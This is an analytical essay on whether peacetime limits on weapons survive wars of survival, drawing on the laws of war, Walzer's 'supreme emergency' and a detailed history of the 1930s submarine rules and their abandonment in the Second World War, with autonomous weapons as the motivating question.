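# Do legal limits on weapons survive wars for survival? The record of submarines, bombing and gas, and what it implies for autonomous weapons

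## The laws of war, military necessity and what it means for a limit to survive

The laws of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, are the rules states have accepted about how they may fight. Some forbid a weapon outright or forbid certain ways of using it. States tend to agree to such limits in peacetime, when they are easy to keep, and to learn later what they give up by keeping them. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine should not, as a rule, sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were in a place of safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States sent its submarines against Japanese merchant ships without any such condition. The ban on poison gas held up better. Germany and Britain both had gas during the Second World War, and neither used it in battle against the other.

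Autonomous weapons now raise the same issue. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition covers a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on any it finds without anyone approving the strike, but not a drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link. Proposed limits often depend on human control, meaning the human judgement that a rule requires over what a weapon attacks, when and where. States took up the subject in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

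Peter W. Singer, an American writer on warfare, compared autonomous weapons with submarines in a 2016 newspaper interview, asking what would happen "once submarines are no longer a new technology, and we're losing". *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), disagrees with him, citing the First World War as evidence that peacetime commitments do not lapse automatically when a country is fighting for its survival. History can help settle this disagreement only if we are clear about what the rules are and what it would mean for one to survive.

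### Treaties, custom and the basic rules

Treaty law consists of written agreements that bind the states that join them, and many treaties let a state leave after giving notice. Customary law consists of rules, written or not, that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In 1900, for instance, the US Supreme Court held that the navy could not keep the Cuban coastal fishing boats it had captured during the war with Spain. A centuries-old practice of leaving fishermen alone protected the boats, although no treaty did.

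In *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, a volume for the US Naval War College, Mallison recounts the case and argues that custom has done more than treaties to develop the laws of war. He thinks peacetime negotiators worry about their countries' future security and hesitate over rules unlikely to withstand a war. A government can leave a treaty by sending a letter, but it cannot leave a customary rule that way. The customary rule may change, however, if enough states break it for long enough.

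The most basic rule about targets is distinction, which requires those who fight to tell civilians from combatants and direct their attacks only at military targets. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, called this a cardinal principle in its advisory opinion on the *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), and concluded that states must therefore never use weapons incapable of distinguishing civilian from military targets. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful. An air force that bombs a munitions plant may foresee that people living nearby will die, but it does not break the law by that fact alone if the harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. It may not aim at the residents. The principle of military necessity permits the force needed to defeat an enemy, but only so far as the laws of war do not forbid it.

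No police force enforces the laws of war. According to Mallison, states follow them mainly because they believe it is in their interest. That belief depends on reciprocity, meaning that a state keeps a limit because its enemy does, and only for as long as its enemy does. When the enemy stops, the state may resort to a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act of war intended to make the enemy end its unlawful acts. A genuine reprisal ends when the enemy's violation ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 narrowed the range of people against whom a state may direct reprisals, and banned reprisals against the wounded, the sick and the shipwrecked.

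Some limits make it unlawful to build or keep a weapon, while others restrict only when, how or against whom a state may use it. The submarine rules of the 1930s restricted only use, so every navy with submarines already had the means to break them when it went to war. A state that has given up a weapon entirely needs time to rearm, and its neighbours may notice. But a ban on possession does not automatically ban use. The International Court of Justice found that the treaties on making, holding, deploying and testing nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban on their use but did not amount to one.

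### What counts as surviving

A limit is tested only when a state has the weapon, expects to gain by using it, and is under existential pressure. Existential pressure means that a government believes an enemy may destroy or conquer its state unless it uses every effective means. A country without submarines cannot break the rules on submarine warfare, so its compliance is not evidence that those rules would hold under such pressure.

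Under those conditions, a limit survives to the extent that states keep refraining from what it forbids, so it can survive in part.

| Outcome | What states do |
|---|---|
| Kept | They could gain from the weapon and refrain, whoever the enemy is |
| Kept towards some enemies only | They refrain against an enemy able to retaliate, and use the weapon on one that is not |
| Broken but still invoked | They use the weapon while pleading an exception or a reprisal, or while condemning the enemy for the same act |
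| Lawfully abandoned | They withdraw from the limit, or let it expire, by the proper procedure and before using the weapon |
| Broken and later restored | They use the weapon during the war, then renew the limit and go back to keeping it |

Real cases do not always fit a single row. The ICRC essay describes an exception from 1914. The 1868 Saint Petersburg Declaration had banned incendiary bullets, but they turned out to be very effective against the observation balloons that directed artillery fire. German pilots received written orders to use them on balloons and never on other aircraft. British and French pilots demanded similar papers because they feared summary execution if caught with the ammunition. The limit gave way for balloons but held for other aircraft, and the pilots who broke it plainly thought it still applied.

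Aerial bombing shows why dates matter. In 1899 states agreed not to drop projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. France and Germany refused to renew the commitment in 1907, seven years before the war. The war therefore did not cause them to abandon this limit, and their air raids of 1914 to 1918 did not breach it. Even so, governments continued to justify what they bombed. When French aircraft attacked factories at Ludwigshafen in May 1915, France defended the risk to workers and civilians by pointing out that the plants made the gas Germany had just begun to use at the front. Gas belongs in the last row of the table, at least for that war and its aftermath, because armies used it from 1915 and states strengthened the prohibition in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

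For a long time, lawful abandonment was the rarest of these outcomes. The International Court of Justice observed in 1996 that no state had ever used the withdrawal clauses in the treaties that codified humanitarian law.

Reprisals make the middle row hard to interpret. A government that calls its act a reprisal concedes that the act would otherwise be unlawful, so the rule formally remains intact. Germany defended its submarine zones as a reprisal for British illegalities at sea, and Britain defended its long-distance blockade as a reprisal for German ones. Mallison accepts that these claims alone could support the conclusion that the law had not changed, but adds that both methods persisted through two world wars, which may suggest that it had. One test is whether the state stopped, or offered to stop, when its enemy did. If it did neither, it had abandoned the rule and was using the word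 "reprisal" mainly as cover.

### The argument that survival overrides the law

In 1932 the British statesman Stanley Baldwin doubted that any ban on bombing would work in war. He wrote that a man with his back to the wall, about to be killed, would use whatever weapon he had, "whatever undertaking he has given about it". The American political philosopher Michael Walzer critiques this passage in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

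The argument is that when a state faces destruction and only forbidden means can prevent it, the state may use them, because its survival outranks the rule. Baldwin's own conclusion is slightly different, since he predicts that the state *will* use them. Walzer points out that "necessary" can mean either inevitable or essential, and Baldwin moves between the two. These meanings need separating because a limit might bind a desperate state in law and morals but still fail every time, or it might have no moral claim on the state but hold because breaking it would bring no advantage.

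The premise that the state faces destruction is often plainly false. Walzer observes that soldiers and statesmen say their backs are to the wall whenever defeat looks close, and defeat can mean a minor border change, humiliation for the leaders, a heavy indemnity, the end of national independence, or the murder of millions. Baldwin's comparison with a man about to die fits only the worst of these outcomes. Walzer does not accept the comparison even then, because people sometimes accept death rather than kill the innocent, and others often think they have a duty to do so.

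The premise that only the forbidden means will do contains two claims, that nothing else would work and that the forbidden means would. A government in a crisis can seldom show either. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), the international relations scholar Alex Bellamy goes further and argues that better alternatives always exist. He says leaders in an emergency may accept a higher risk of killing enemy civilians when attacking military targets, which gives them considerable room to act without ever targeting civilians. "Always" is a strong claim about wars that nobody has fought yet, but Bellamy rightly puts the burden of proof on the government that says it has run out of options.

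That leaves the ranking of survival above the rule, over which lawyers and philosophers have fought hardest.

### Kriegsraison and its rival

German writers of the nineteenth century gave that ranking its boldest legal form in the maxim *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier*, which roughly means that necessity in war comes before the customs of war. Schmitt (2010) writes in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* that its adherents would set the law aside when breaking it was the only way to avoid severe danger, and also when obeying it might jeopardise the ultimate objectives of the war. The second condition is much broader, because even an army trying to conquer its neighbour has ultimate objectives, and almost any rule might get in their way.

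Defenders of Kriegsraison took a rule with no exception in it to show only that its drafters thought it generally compatible with military needs, according to Hayashi's doctoral thesis, *Military necessity* (2017). If the rule conflicted with an actual need, they argued, the need prevailed and made the act lawful. Hayashi classes the plea of national self-preservation as a more radical form of the same idea. Kriegsraison remained influential among German military and international lawyers until 1945, but it had fierce critics elsewhere. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of war, told a meeting of American international lawyers in 1921 that either the doctrine must go or international law would end. The war crimes courts rejected it after the Second World War.

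The rival view, now the orthodox one, is that the rules already account for necessity. When states draft a limit, they weigh what armies need against the suffering the limit would prevent, and the text is their compromise. A state that later pleads necessity to override the rule is counting it twice. Francis Lieber's 1863 code for the Union army in the American Civil War contained an early form of this view. It defined military necessity as measures that are both indispensable for winning and lawful.

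The wording of later treaties supports the orthodox view. Drafters wrote in an exception for necessity where they wanted one, which would have been pointless if necessity already overrode every rule. The Hague rules of 1907 let an army destroy enemy property if the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The 1954 convention on cultural property has a similar clause, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lets a state lay waste to territory under its own control in cases of imperative necessity.

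General international law lets a state plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But in its articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, ruled out the plea for obligations that explicitly or implicitly exclude it. Some humanitarian treaties exclude it explicitly. The Commission reasoned that others do so implicitly, because their drafters meant them to apply in situations of abnormal peril. The ICRC's *Necessity defence*, a glossary entry, likewise states that humanitarian law is meant for emergencies, so an emergency does not excuse breaking it unless a particular rule allows it. The Commission also held that self-defence does not excuse such breaches, so the victim of an attack must follow the same humanitarian rules as the aggressor.

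This seems right as a statement of the law, but it is less secure as history, because drafters can weigh only what they can imagine. In a passage Mallison quotes, an American tribunal remarked after the Second World War that the Hague rules dated from a time when armies moved on foot, by horse and by rail, and when the military aeroplane was hardly more than a dream. A government facing conquest could plausibly say that the drafters did not have its situation in mind. The legal answer also has no bearing on Baldwin's prediction, because states can break a rule even if it has no exceptions.

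### Supreme emergency

Walzer offers a moral exception much narrower than Kriegsraison. He calls it "supreme emergency", a phrase Winston Churchill used of Britain's position in 1939, and requires the danger to be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The enslavement or massacre of a people qualifies, but ordinary defeat does not, and Nazism is his model of such a threat. Even then, a state may attack the innocent only if it has no other means of fighting and winning. Walzer thinks Britain met this test for a time after the fall of France in 1940, a judgement that historians and philosophers dispute.

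Under Walzer's exception, the rule still applies and the people who override it still wrong their victims. According to Bellamy, Walzer regards a justified breach as a moral tragedy and thinks British leaders were right to withhold honours after the war from Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing. Under Kriegsraison, by contrast, necessity makes the act lawful and leaves nothing to answer for.

The main objection is that this position is inconsistent with the rest of Walzer's theory. Elsewhere he bases civilian immunity on individual rights and says that no one may attack civilians at any time. Bellamy argues that if a community's survival can outweigh those rights, they were only ever one consideration to be weighed against others, and Walzer has slipped into the utilitarian reasoning he rejects. Walzer partly concedes the difficulty, granting that a person may not kill innocent bystanders to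 save his own life and admitting that he is not sure why a nation should be allowed to do more. The number of lives at stake cannot explain the difference, because big nations would then have more rights than small ones. He falls back on the idea that a world in which whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable in a way that a world with individual murders is not.

Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, arguing that the exception is tightly confined and consistent with both the value Walzer places on political community and his view that morality has more than one source. This defence may succeed as philosophy, but it does not address Bellamy's practical worry that any exception weakens the rule against attacking civilians, one of the most important restraints on modern war.

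### What the International Court of Justice left undecided

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice and does not settle a dispute between states. The judges found by eleven votes to three that there was no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such, and agreed unanimously that any use would have to comply with humanitarian law. They split seven to seven on a further paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. It said that the use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war, but that the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with the very survival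 of a state at stake.

The Court gave several reasons for stopping there. It did not have enough before it to be certain that every possible use would break the rules. It also said it could not ignore each state's right to survival, and therefore to self-defence, or the policy of deterrence, which a considerable part of the international community had adhered to for many years.

The Court did not say that survival overrides the law, but its judges disagreed about how much it had implied. Judge Guillaume reasoned that if the law has no rule for the extreme case, states remain free to act, so the Court had in effect recognised deterrence as legal. President Bedjaoui, whose vote carried the paragraph, insisted that it recorded an uncertainty and could not be read that way. He held that self-defence could not release a state from the fundamental norms of humanitarian law. Judge Fleischhauer wanted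 to permit the use of nuclear weapons only as a last resort, and only if it was proportionate. Judges Koroma and Weeramantry thought every use unlawful. Vice-President Schwebel, who thought some uses lawful, complained that the Court had declared it had no opinion on the gravest issue of the age.

The reservation is hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier statement, in the same opinion, that force which is proportionate in self-defence must also meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Hayashi suggests a possible explanation. The law on when a state may resort to force is separate from the law on how it may fight, and the drafters of the second may not have resolved every conflict with the first. If so, the gap is real but small, because the reservation concerned nuclear weapons and rested partly on a practice of deterrence that a government could not simply invoke for another weapon.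 The Court also found that humanitarian principles apply to all weapons, including future ones, which would include autonomous weapons.

### Who decides that a state is in danger

Koroma also objected that, by making the answer depend on the survival of the state, the Court had let the states disposed to use such weapons judge whether they might. The problem extends beyond nuclear law. In the laws of war, as Mallison notes, the same national officials make claims on behalf of their state and decide what the law allows. They do so in wartime, when, in Bellamy's words, "every nation believes that it is confronting a supreme danger". It is also hard to reserve an exception for the side that deserves it, because few governments have thought their own war unjust. Walzer means his exception for states fighting a just war, but *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, a chapter on his doctrine, considers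 whether it should apply neutrally, so that an enemy could use it too.

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Churchill, who used it while pressing for Britain to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway and cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Walzer calls this "rhetorical heightening", because the war had barely started in the west and Churchill himself did not think there was a crisis yet. British ships laid the mines on 8 April 1940, before the real emergency began. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore. It was responding less to the mines than to months of British planning, which it had been able to follow.

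Claimed and actual existential pressure need separate evidence. Speeches and diplomatic notes show what a government claimed, while cabinet minutes, orders and staff studies come closer to showing what it believed. A government that sincerely but wrongly believes it is about to fall tests a limit as severely as one that really is, although whether the belief was correct bears on whether a breach was justified. If a government breaks a limit for convenience and later claims that its survival was at stake, the breach shows that the limit was weak against ordinary temptation, but not whether it would have held in a war for survival.

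## The cost of obeying a rule: the London submarine rules, 1930 to 1945

Three navies abandoned the London submarine rules during the Second World War and adopted unrestricted submarine warfare, which means sinking merchant ships without warning and without securing the safety of those aboard. They did so at different times and under different degrees of danger. Obeying the rules had also been a military handicap from the first day of the war. We can therefore ask whether the navies abandoned the rules because they feared destruction, or whether the ordinary handicap was reason enough.

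### What the rule required

According to Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, the older law of naval war treated a merchant ship as a civilian object even if it flew the enemy's flag. A warship could capture it but could not simply sink it. The warship signalled it to stop and sent a boarding party to examine its papers and cargo, a procedure called visit and search. If the ship was liable to capture, the captor put some of his own sailors aboard and sent it into port, where a prize court decided whether he could keep it.

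Sinking the ship at sea was a fallback. According to a summary published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1935), a captor could destroy an enemy prize if it was unseaworthy, if the enemy might retake it, or if he had no crew to spare. He first had to get everyone aboard to safety. He also had to seal the ship's papers and take them with him for the prize court, where neutral owners of innocent cargo could seek compensation. The same article describes sinking as the weaker side's measure, because a captor who can bring a valuable ship home will not choose to destroy it.

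Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied this procedure to submarines. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to place "passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or offered "active resistance to visit or search". Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land, or another vessel able to take the people aboard, was close enough given the sea and weather. In *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, written during the war, the American jurist George Grafton Wilson interpreted the standard as requiring that people be as free from risk as they had been before the sinking, though not as comfortable, and he thought a submarine would hardly meet it.

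The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the 1930 treaty. Most of it expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. In November 1936 the same powers restated that article in a protocol and invited other states to join. Germany was the first to accept, on 23 November. By the outbreak of war 48 states had joined, and Robertson notes that they included every later belligerent except Romania.

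### Where the text came from

In the First World War German submarines (U-boats) sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships, totalling over twelve million tons, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). One of them killed 1,198 people when it sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, which its delegate Lord Lee called "a weapon of murder and piracy". The other powers deplored what Germany had done but wanted to keep their submarines. Britain also had a strategic motive. In 1927 its director of naval intelligence acknowledged that it had "more to fear from submarines" than any other power, as quoted by the Naval Submarine League.

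The conference agreed on a treaty that would have gone further than the later rules. The powers recognised in its fourth article "the practical impossibility of using submarines as commerce destroyers" without violating the protection owed to civilians, so they banned that use entirely. Another article made anyone who broke the rules liable to punishment as if for piracy, even if a superior had ordered the act. France never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect.

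The 1930 text omitted both the total ban and the piracy clause. It allowed a submarine to attack merchant ships if it followed the procedure for surface warships, which the same governments had declared practically impossible for submarines eight years earlier. Read literally, this was still close to a ban, but the ban was not explicit, and each navy would find out only in wartime how much it was giving up.

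Neither the 1930 treaty nor the 1936 protocol said whether a merchant ship with a gun on its deck was still a merchant ship, a gap the drafters knew about. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, recount that the Italian delegate at Washington asked for a definition of a merchant ship. Elihu Root, the American delegate, replied that the term "could not be made clearer by the addition of definitions". But Wilson points out that the United States had admitted in 1916 that arming merchant ships put submarines under restrictions that did not seem just or reasonable.

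States took the rule seriously while they were at peace. When submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning during the Spanish Civil War, nine states agreed at Nyon in September 1937 that their forces would counter-attack any submarine that did this and destroy it if possible. These states gave up little by enforcing the rule against other countries' submarines.

### Why obeying was dangerous

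A submarine's main protection is that its enemies cannot see it. To stop and search a ship, it had to surface, stay close by, and send across men from its small crew. Dönitz's defence lawyer at Nuremberg, Otto Kranzbühler, argued that a single shell was nearly always fatal to a submarine but usually did a merchant ship very little harm. According to a 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a submarine "isn't even a safe place for its own personnel", and the average one was too slow and too lightly gunned to stop many merchant ships from trying to escape. It also could not take the passengers and crew of a large ship aboard. In the open ocean, with no land or other vessel nearby, a commander who wanted to obey the rules usually had to let his target go.

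British precautions made it more dangerous for submarines to obey the rules. Under the Admiralty's 1938 handbook, once an enemy began sinking ships without warning, merchant captains could open fire on a submarine before it attacked or demanded surrender. Britain armed its merchant fleet and ordered captains to radio the position of any submarine they sighted, which could bring aircraft within minutes. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had also ordered captains to ram U-boats if they could.

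Each of these orders made sense for a ship that expected to be torpedoed without warning, but together they made it close to suicidal for a submarine to give a warning. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) reports that prewar US doctrine had already barred submarines from even attempting visit and search of a merchant ship sailing alone, because it might be armed. Holwitt, a US Navy submariner and historian, adds that the doctrine did allow surprise attacks on convoyed ships, troopships and ships that were clearly armed.

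On 12 December 1939, the British submarine *Salmon* lost a chance to sink the German liner *Bremen* because it obeyed the rules. It sighted the liner about 2,000 yards away and could have torpedoed it while submerged, but it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop. A German aircraft then appeared and drove the submarine off. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, reports that the *Bremen* was serving as a troopship and was therefore a lawful target. The submarine's captain wrote afterwards that he had considered himself bound by international law.

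Britain could bear such losses more easily than Germany. Its surface fleet cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas early in the war, with little help from submarines. Germany had no comparable surface fleet, so the rule took away its best means of attacking British trade.

### The collapse in the Atlantic

German submarines began the war under orders to obey the protocol. The navy had copied it into the prize regulations it issued to submarine commanders. Hitler wanted restraint because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain, and because unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the previous war. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, repeated the order by radio on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war.

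That evening *U-30* torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* about 250 miles north-west of Ireland and killed 112 people. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that it was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and that the evening was clear. He does not think Lemp meant to sink a passenger liner, and attributes the error largely to the aggressive training of the U-boat force. Britain declared the attack deliberate and took it as evidence that Germany had adopted a policy of sinking without warning. The 1938 handbook had made such a policy the condition for firing first.

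Other U-boat crews behaved very differently that month. *The 1942 Laconia Order* (Bennett, 2011) describes how the crew of *U-47* pulled a sailor from the freighter *Bosnia* out of the sea and gave him artificial respiration. Six days later the captain of *U-48* gave bread and bandages to survivors of the *Firby* and promised to radio Churchill to send help. Churchill confirmed to the House of Commons that he had received the message. These commanders were trying to honour the rule's purpose, but they did not satisfy its text, because an open boat in the Atlantic was not a place of safety.

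Pressure to change the orders built quickly. On 22 September a German naval staff paper proposed that the leadership tacitly approve attacks on darkened ships in waters used only by the British. Captains would record in their logs that they had mistaken the victims for warships. At Nuremberg Dönitz testified that this was one staff officer's paper and that the navy never issued it as an order. Even so, whoever proposed the false logs expected the rule to matter to somebody. The British ramming order gave German submariners a better argument to put to their superiors, and on 17 October Germany ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.

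Later orders removed most of the remaining restrictions. In late November or early December Dönitz drafted Order 154, which told crews to be harsh and not to attempt rescues. From early April 1940 British submarines in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, had orders to attack all German vessels without warning by day and all vessels, including neutral ones, by night. Churchill announced the policy on 8 May. Bennett writes that by late summer Germany had effectively renounced the protocol and its submarines were attacking British shipping without official restriction. Germany also declared large parts of the North Atlantic an operational zone and disclaimed responsibility for any ship that entered it.

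The parties never agreed on when the rule broke down. Prosecutors at Nuremberg said Germany had ignored it from 3 September 1939, while Dönitz said the navy had stayed within the law throughout. Legro's dates fit the orders better. He writes that Germany had largely abandoned the rule towards Britain by October 1939, and that Britain did the same towards Germany in the spring of 1940. On this record, the rule broke down in stages, as each side's precautions gave the other a reason to drop one more part of the procedure.

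Neutral ships also lost their protection. In the summer of 1940 Britain began refusing port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral owners into British service or into trades Britain considered essential. Mallison and Mallison argue that these ships had become part of the British war effort, so Germany could lawfully attack them. This partly explains the German zones, but a submarine captain who fired without warning could not tell a neutral ship working for Britain from one that was not.

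### The *Laconia*

On 12 September 1942 *U-156*, under Werner Hartenstein, sank the British troopship *Laconia* off West Africa. The ship was carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, as well as British and Polish soldiers and 80 civilians. When Hartenstein learned who was in the water, he called other submarines to help and broadcast an uncoded message promising not to attack any ship that came to the rescue, provided nobody attacked him. Dönitz sent two more U-boats and an Italian submarine and asked the Vichy French authorities for ships. The crews towed lifeboats, treated the wounded and let survivors crowd onto their decks.

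On 16 September an American B-24 bomber from Ascension Island found *U-156* towing lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag. The crew radioed their base, which knew of no friendly submarines in the area and told them to attack. The bombs killed or wounded many of the survivors and damaged the submarine. Mallison and Mallison consider that, on the face of it, both the officer who gave the order and the pilot who carried it out were guilty of a war crime. The Army Air Forces did not investigate.

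Dönitz responded the next day with the Laconia order, which forbade all rescue, including righting capsized lifeboats and handing over food and water. The exceptions were survivors with useful information, and captains and chief engineers, whom U-boats already had orders to capture. In the order's words, rescue "runs counter to the rudimentary demands of warfare". Readers could take the order as an instruction not to endanger the submarine or as a hint to kill the people in the water.

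Most U-boat captains did neither of these things. Bennett concludes from survivors' reports in British and American archives that the order had practically no effect in late 1942. *U-125* gave a lifeboat eight gallons of water on 8 October. The next month *U-172* took 19 survivors aboard while its crew checked and bailed out their boat. One of the few later exceptions came in March 1944, when the crew of *U-852* spent about five hours firing on and throwing grenades at the rafts and wreckage of the Greek steamer *Peleus*, killing survivors. Bennett considers this case unique in the German submarine service.

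The part of the rule that lasted was help for survivors, which carried little risk when no aircraft were about. After sinking a ship, a captain could give the survivors water or point out the course to land. Surfacing to give a warning before an attack endangered his boat and made the attack more likely to fail, and no order required it any longer. Bennett attributes the help to the custom of the sea, an older obligation among sailors towards the shipwrecked, which may be why it outlasted the treaty rule. As Allied air patrols grew, stopping to help became more dangerous, and encounters with survivors became rarer.

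### The American order

The United States had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare. In 1922 the advisory committee to its delegation at the Washington naval conference predicted that public opinion would bring down any government that tried it. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

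The speed of this reversal makes it look like an act of anger. Holwitt shows that it was not. Naval planners had studied a blockade of Japan for three decades under War Plan Orange, and a HistoryNet review of *Execute Against Japan* traces the final year through his findings:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1940 | War Plan Rainbow 3 lets the Pacific and Asiatic fleet commanders mark out "strategical areas" and bar or capture merchant ships there, but not sink them |
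| February 1941 | Stark tells Admiral Thomas Hart of the Asiatic Fleet that he may assume Japan's military controls all merchant shipping in those areas |
| By September 1941 | Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, decide to begin unrestricted warfare when war breaks out, without waiting for a Japanese violation to answer |
| October 1941 | Turner sends word to Hart that authorisation will come within a week of the start of hostilities |
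| 27 November 1941 | Stark tells Hart that authorisation will come at once |

The February message made the biggest change, although on paper the United States still had a rule protecting merchant ships. Stark had approved a presumption that no ship in those areas was a merchant ship. Holwitt records that the navy's General Board, a body of senior advisers, wanted the legal instructions to forbid unrestricted warfare more specifically. The navy did not carry out the recommendation.

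These dates show that the American order was not a reprisal. A Japanese submarine sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the Pearl Harbor attack. The sinking would have given Washington grounds for a reprisal, but the planners had already made their decision, and Holwitt thinks they probably did not know of the sinking when they issued the order. The historian Samuel Flagg Bemis called the American motives "coolly, studiously strategic", in a passage that Morgan endorses in a review of *Execute Against Japan* (2016).

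Who made the decision is less certain. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark and Turner discussed it with the secretary of the navy or President Roosevelt, and he concludes that naval officers reversed national policy almost on their own. The HistoryNet reviewer agrees that there is no record of such a discussion but hesitates to accept that conclusion, because Roosevelt followed naval business closely and valued deniability. If Holwitt is right, the officers who had to fight under the treaty weighed the consequences of breaking it, but the government never did.

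The US Navy broke the rule but never revised it. Holwitt found that the first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor carried written authorisation for unrestricted warfare. When the navy reissued its legal instructions in April 1944, after more than two years of such warfare, it still told submarine commanders that Article 22 bound them.

They gave commanders no weaker limit in its place. Slade Cutter, captain of the *Seahorse*, was disgusted after sinking three Japanese fishing boats in three days, with no survivors. He asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him, "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter left them alone after that, but some other captains kept sinking them.

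In January 1943 Dudley Morton of the *Wahoo* ordered his crew to fire on the survivors and lifeboats of the transport *Buyo Maru*. He reasoned that any soldier who reached shore might kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war from the British army. The torpedo, the gunfire, drowning and fighting in the water killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese. Morton's superiors did not censure him. Holwitt thinks the navy's decision to discard the rules for merchant ships led to the killings, because the navy had not said what limits remained. Most American captains did not follow Morton's example.

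### What the campaigns destroyed

The Nuremberg judgment, as reproduced by the history site PHDN, put the Allied and neutral shipping lost to U-boats at "millions of tons". In two months of 1942, U-boats sank as many ships as American submarines sank all year. Almost 33,000 of the British merchant navy's 185,000 sailors died in the war, a higher proportion than in any of the armed services, though mines, aircraft and surface ships killed some of them. About three-quarters of U-boat sailors died.

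American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totaling almost 4.8 million tons. Japan began the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping and ended it with roughly 700,000 tons still serviceable. Of 122,000 Japanese merchant sailors, 27,000 died and 89,000 were wounded or otherwise incapacitated. About 16,000 Americans went to sea in submarines, and 3,500 of them died.

Most of the suffering the blockade caused Japan was on land. It cut off food as well as oil, and Holwitt reports that starvation and related illnesses became the leading cause of death among Japanese troops overseas. Officials in Osaka advised people to eat acorns, grasshoppers and sawdust. Nobody knows how many civilians died of hunger. The submarine rules protected people aboard ships, so they would not have prevented this hunger if the United States could have blockaded Japan as tightly with surface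 ships.

### Did necessity break the rule?

The previous section's argument from survival applies only to a state that faces destruction, and none of the three did when it gave its order.

| Navy | Order to attack without warning | Position of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 October 1939, against all enemy merchant ships | Had conquered Poland; little fighting in the west |
| Britain | Early April 1940, in waters near Denmark | At war for seven months; France still undefeated |
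| United States | 7 December 1941, against Japan | Fleet badly damaged; no realistic prospect of conquest |

Germany's case for necessity was especially weak in 1939. It had 26 ocean-going U-boats, about a third of which could be on station at a time, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. According to Legro, Germany expected no significant strategic advantage from immediate unrestricted warfare, only some easier sinkings before Britain organised its convoys. By 1944 Germany faced destruction, but its navy had abandoned the rule years before. Britain was the state whose survival submarines threatened, because it relied on imports by sea, and it had much less to gain from sinking merchant ships itself.

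Holwitt makes the best available argument that the American campaign was necessary. American submarines could operate in Japanese waters from the start, while surface ships could not have made a blockade effective until late in the war. Japan did not convoy its ships systematically until March 1944, so most of them sailed alone, and pre-war doctrine barred attacks on lone merchant ships unless they were clearly armed or carrying troops. Obeying it would have made war on Japanese trade "virtually impossible". American troops would then have landed on islands whose defenders had ample food and ammunition. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping had been the greatest cause of defeat.

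This shows that obeying the rules would have seriously hurt the American war effort. But Holwitt says the submarine campaign was needed for the "total defeat" of Japan, which means it was needed to win rather than to survive. Only the broader half of Kriegsraison would excuse breaking the rules for that reason. Holwitt thinks that without the campaign the war would have lasted longer and might never have ended decisively. He does not suggest that Japan would have conquered the United States.

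The gain also came slowly. American torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and the navy did not fix the main faults until October 1943. Its submarines sank 180 ships in 1942 and 603 in 1944. When Stark acted in December 1941, just after the country entered the war, he expected an advantage but could not have known how well the campaign would eventually go.

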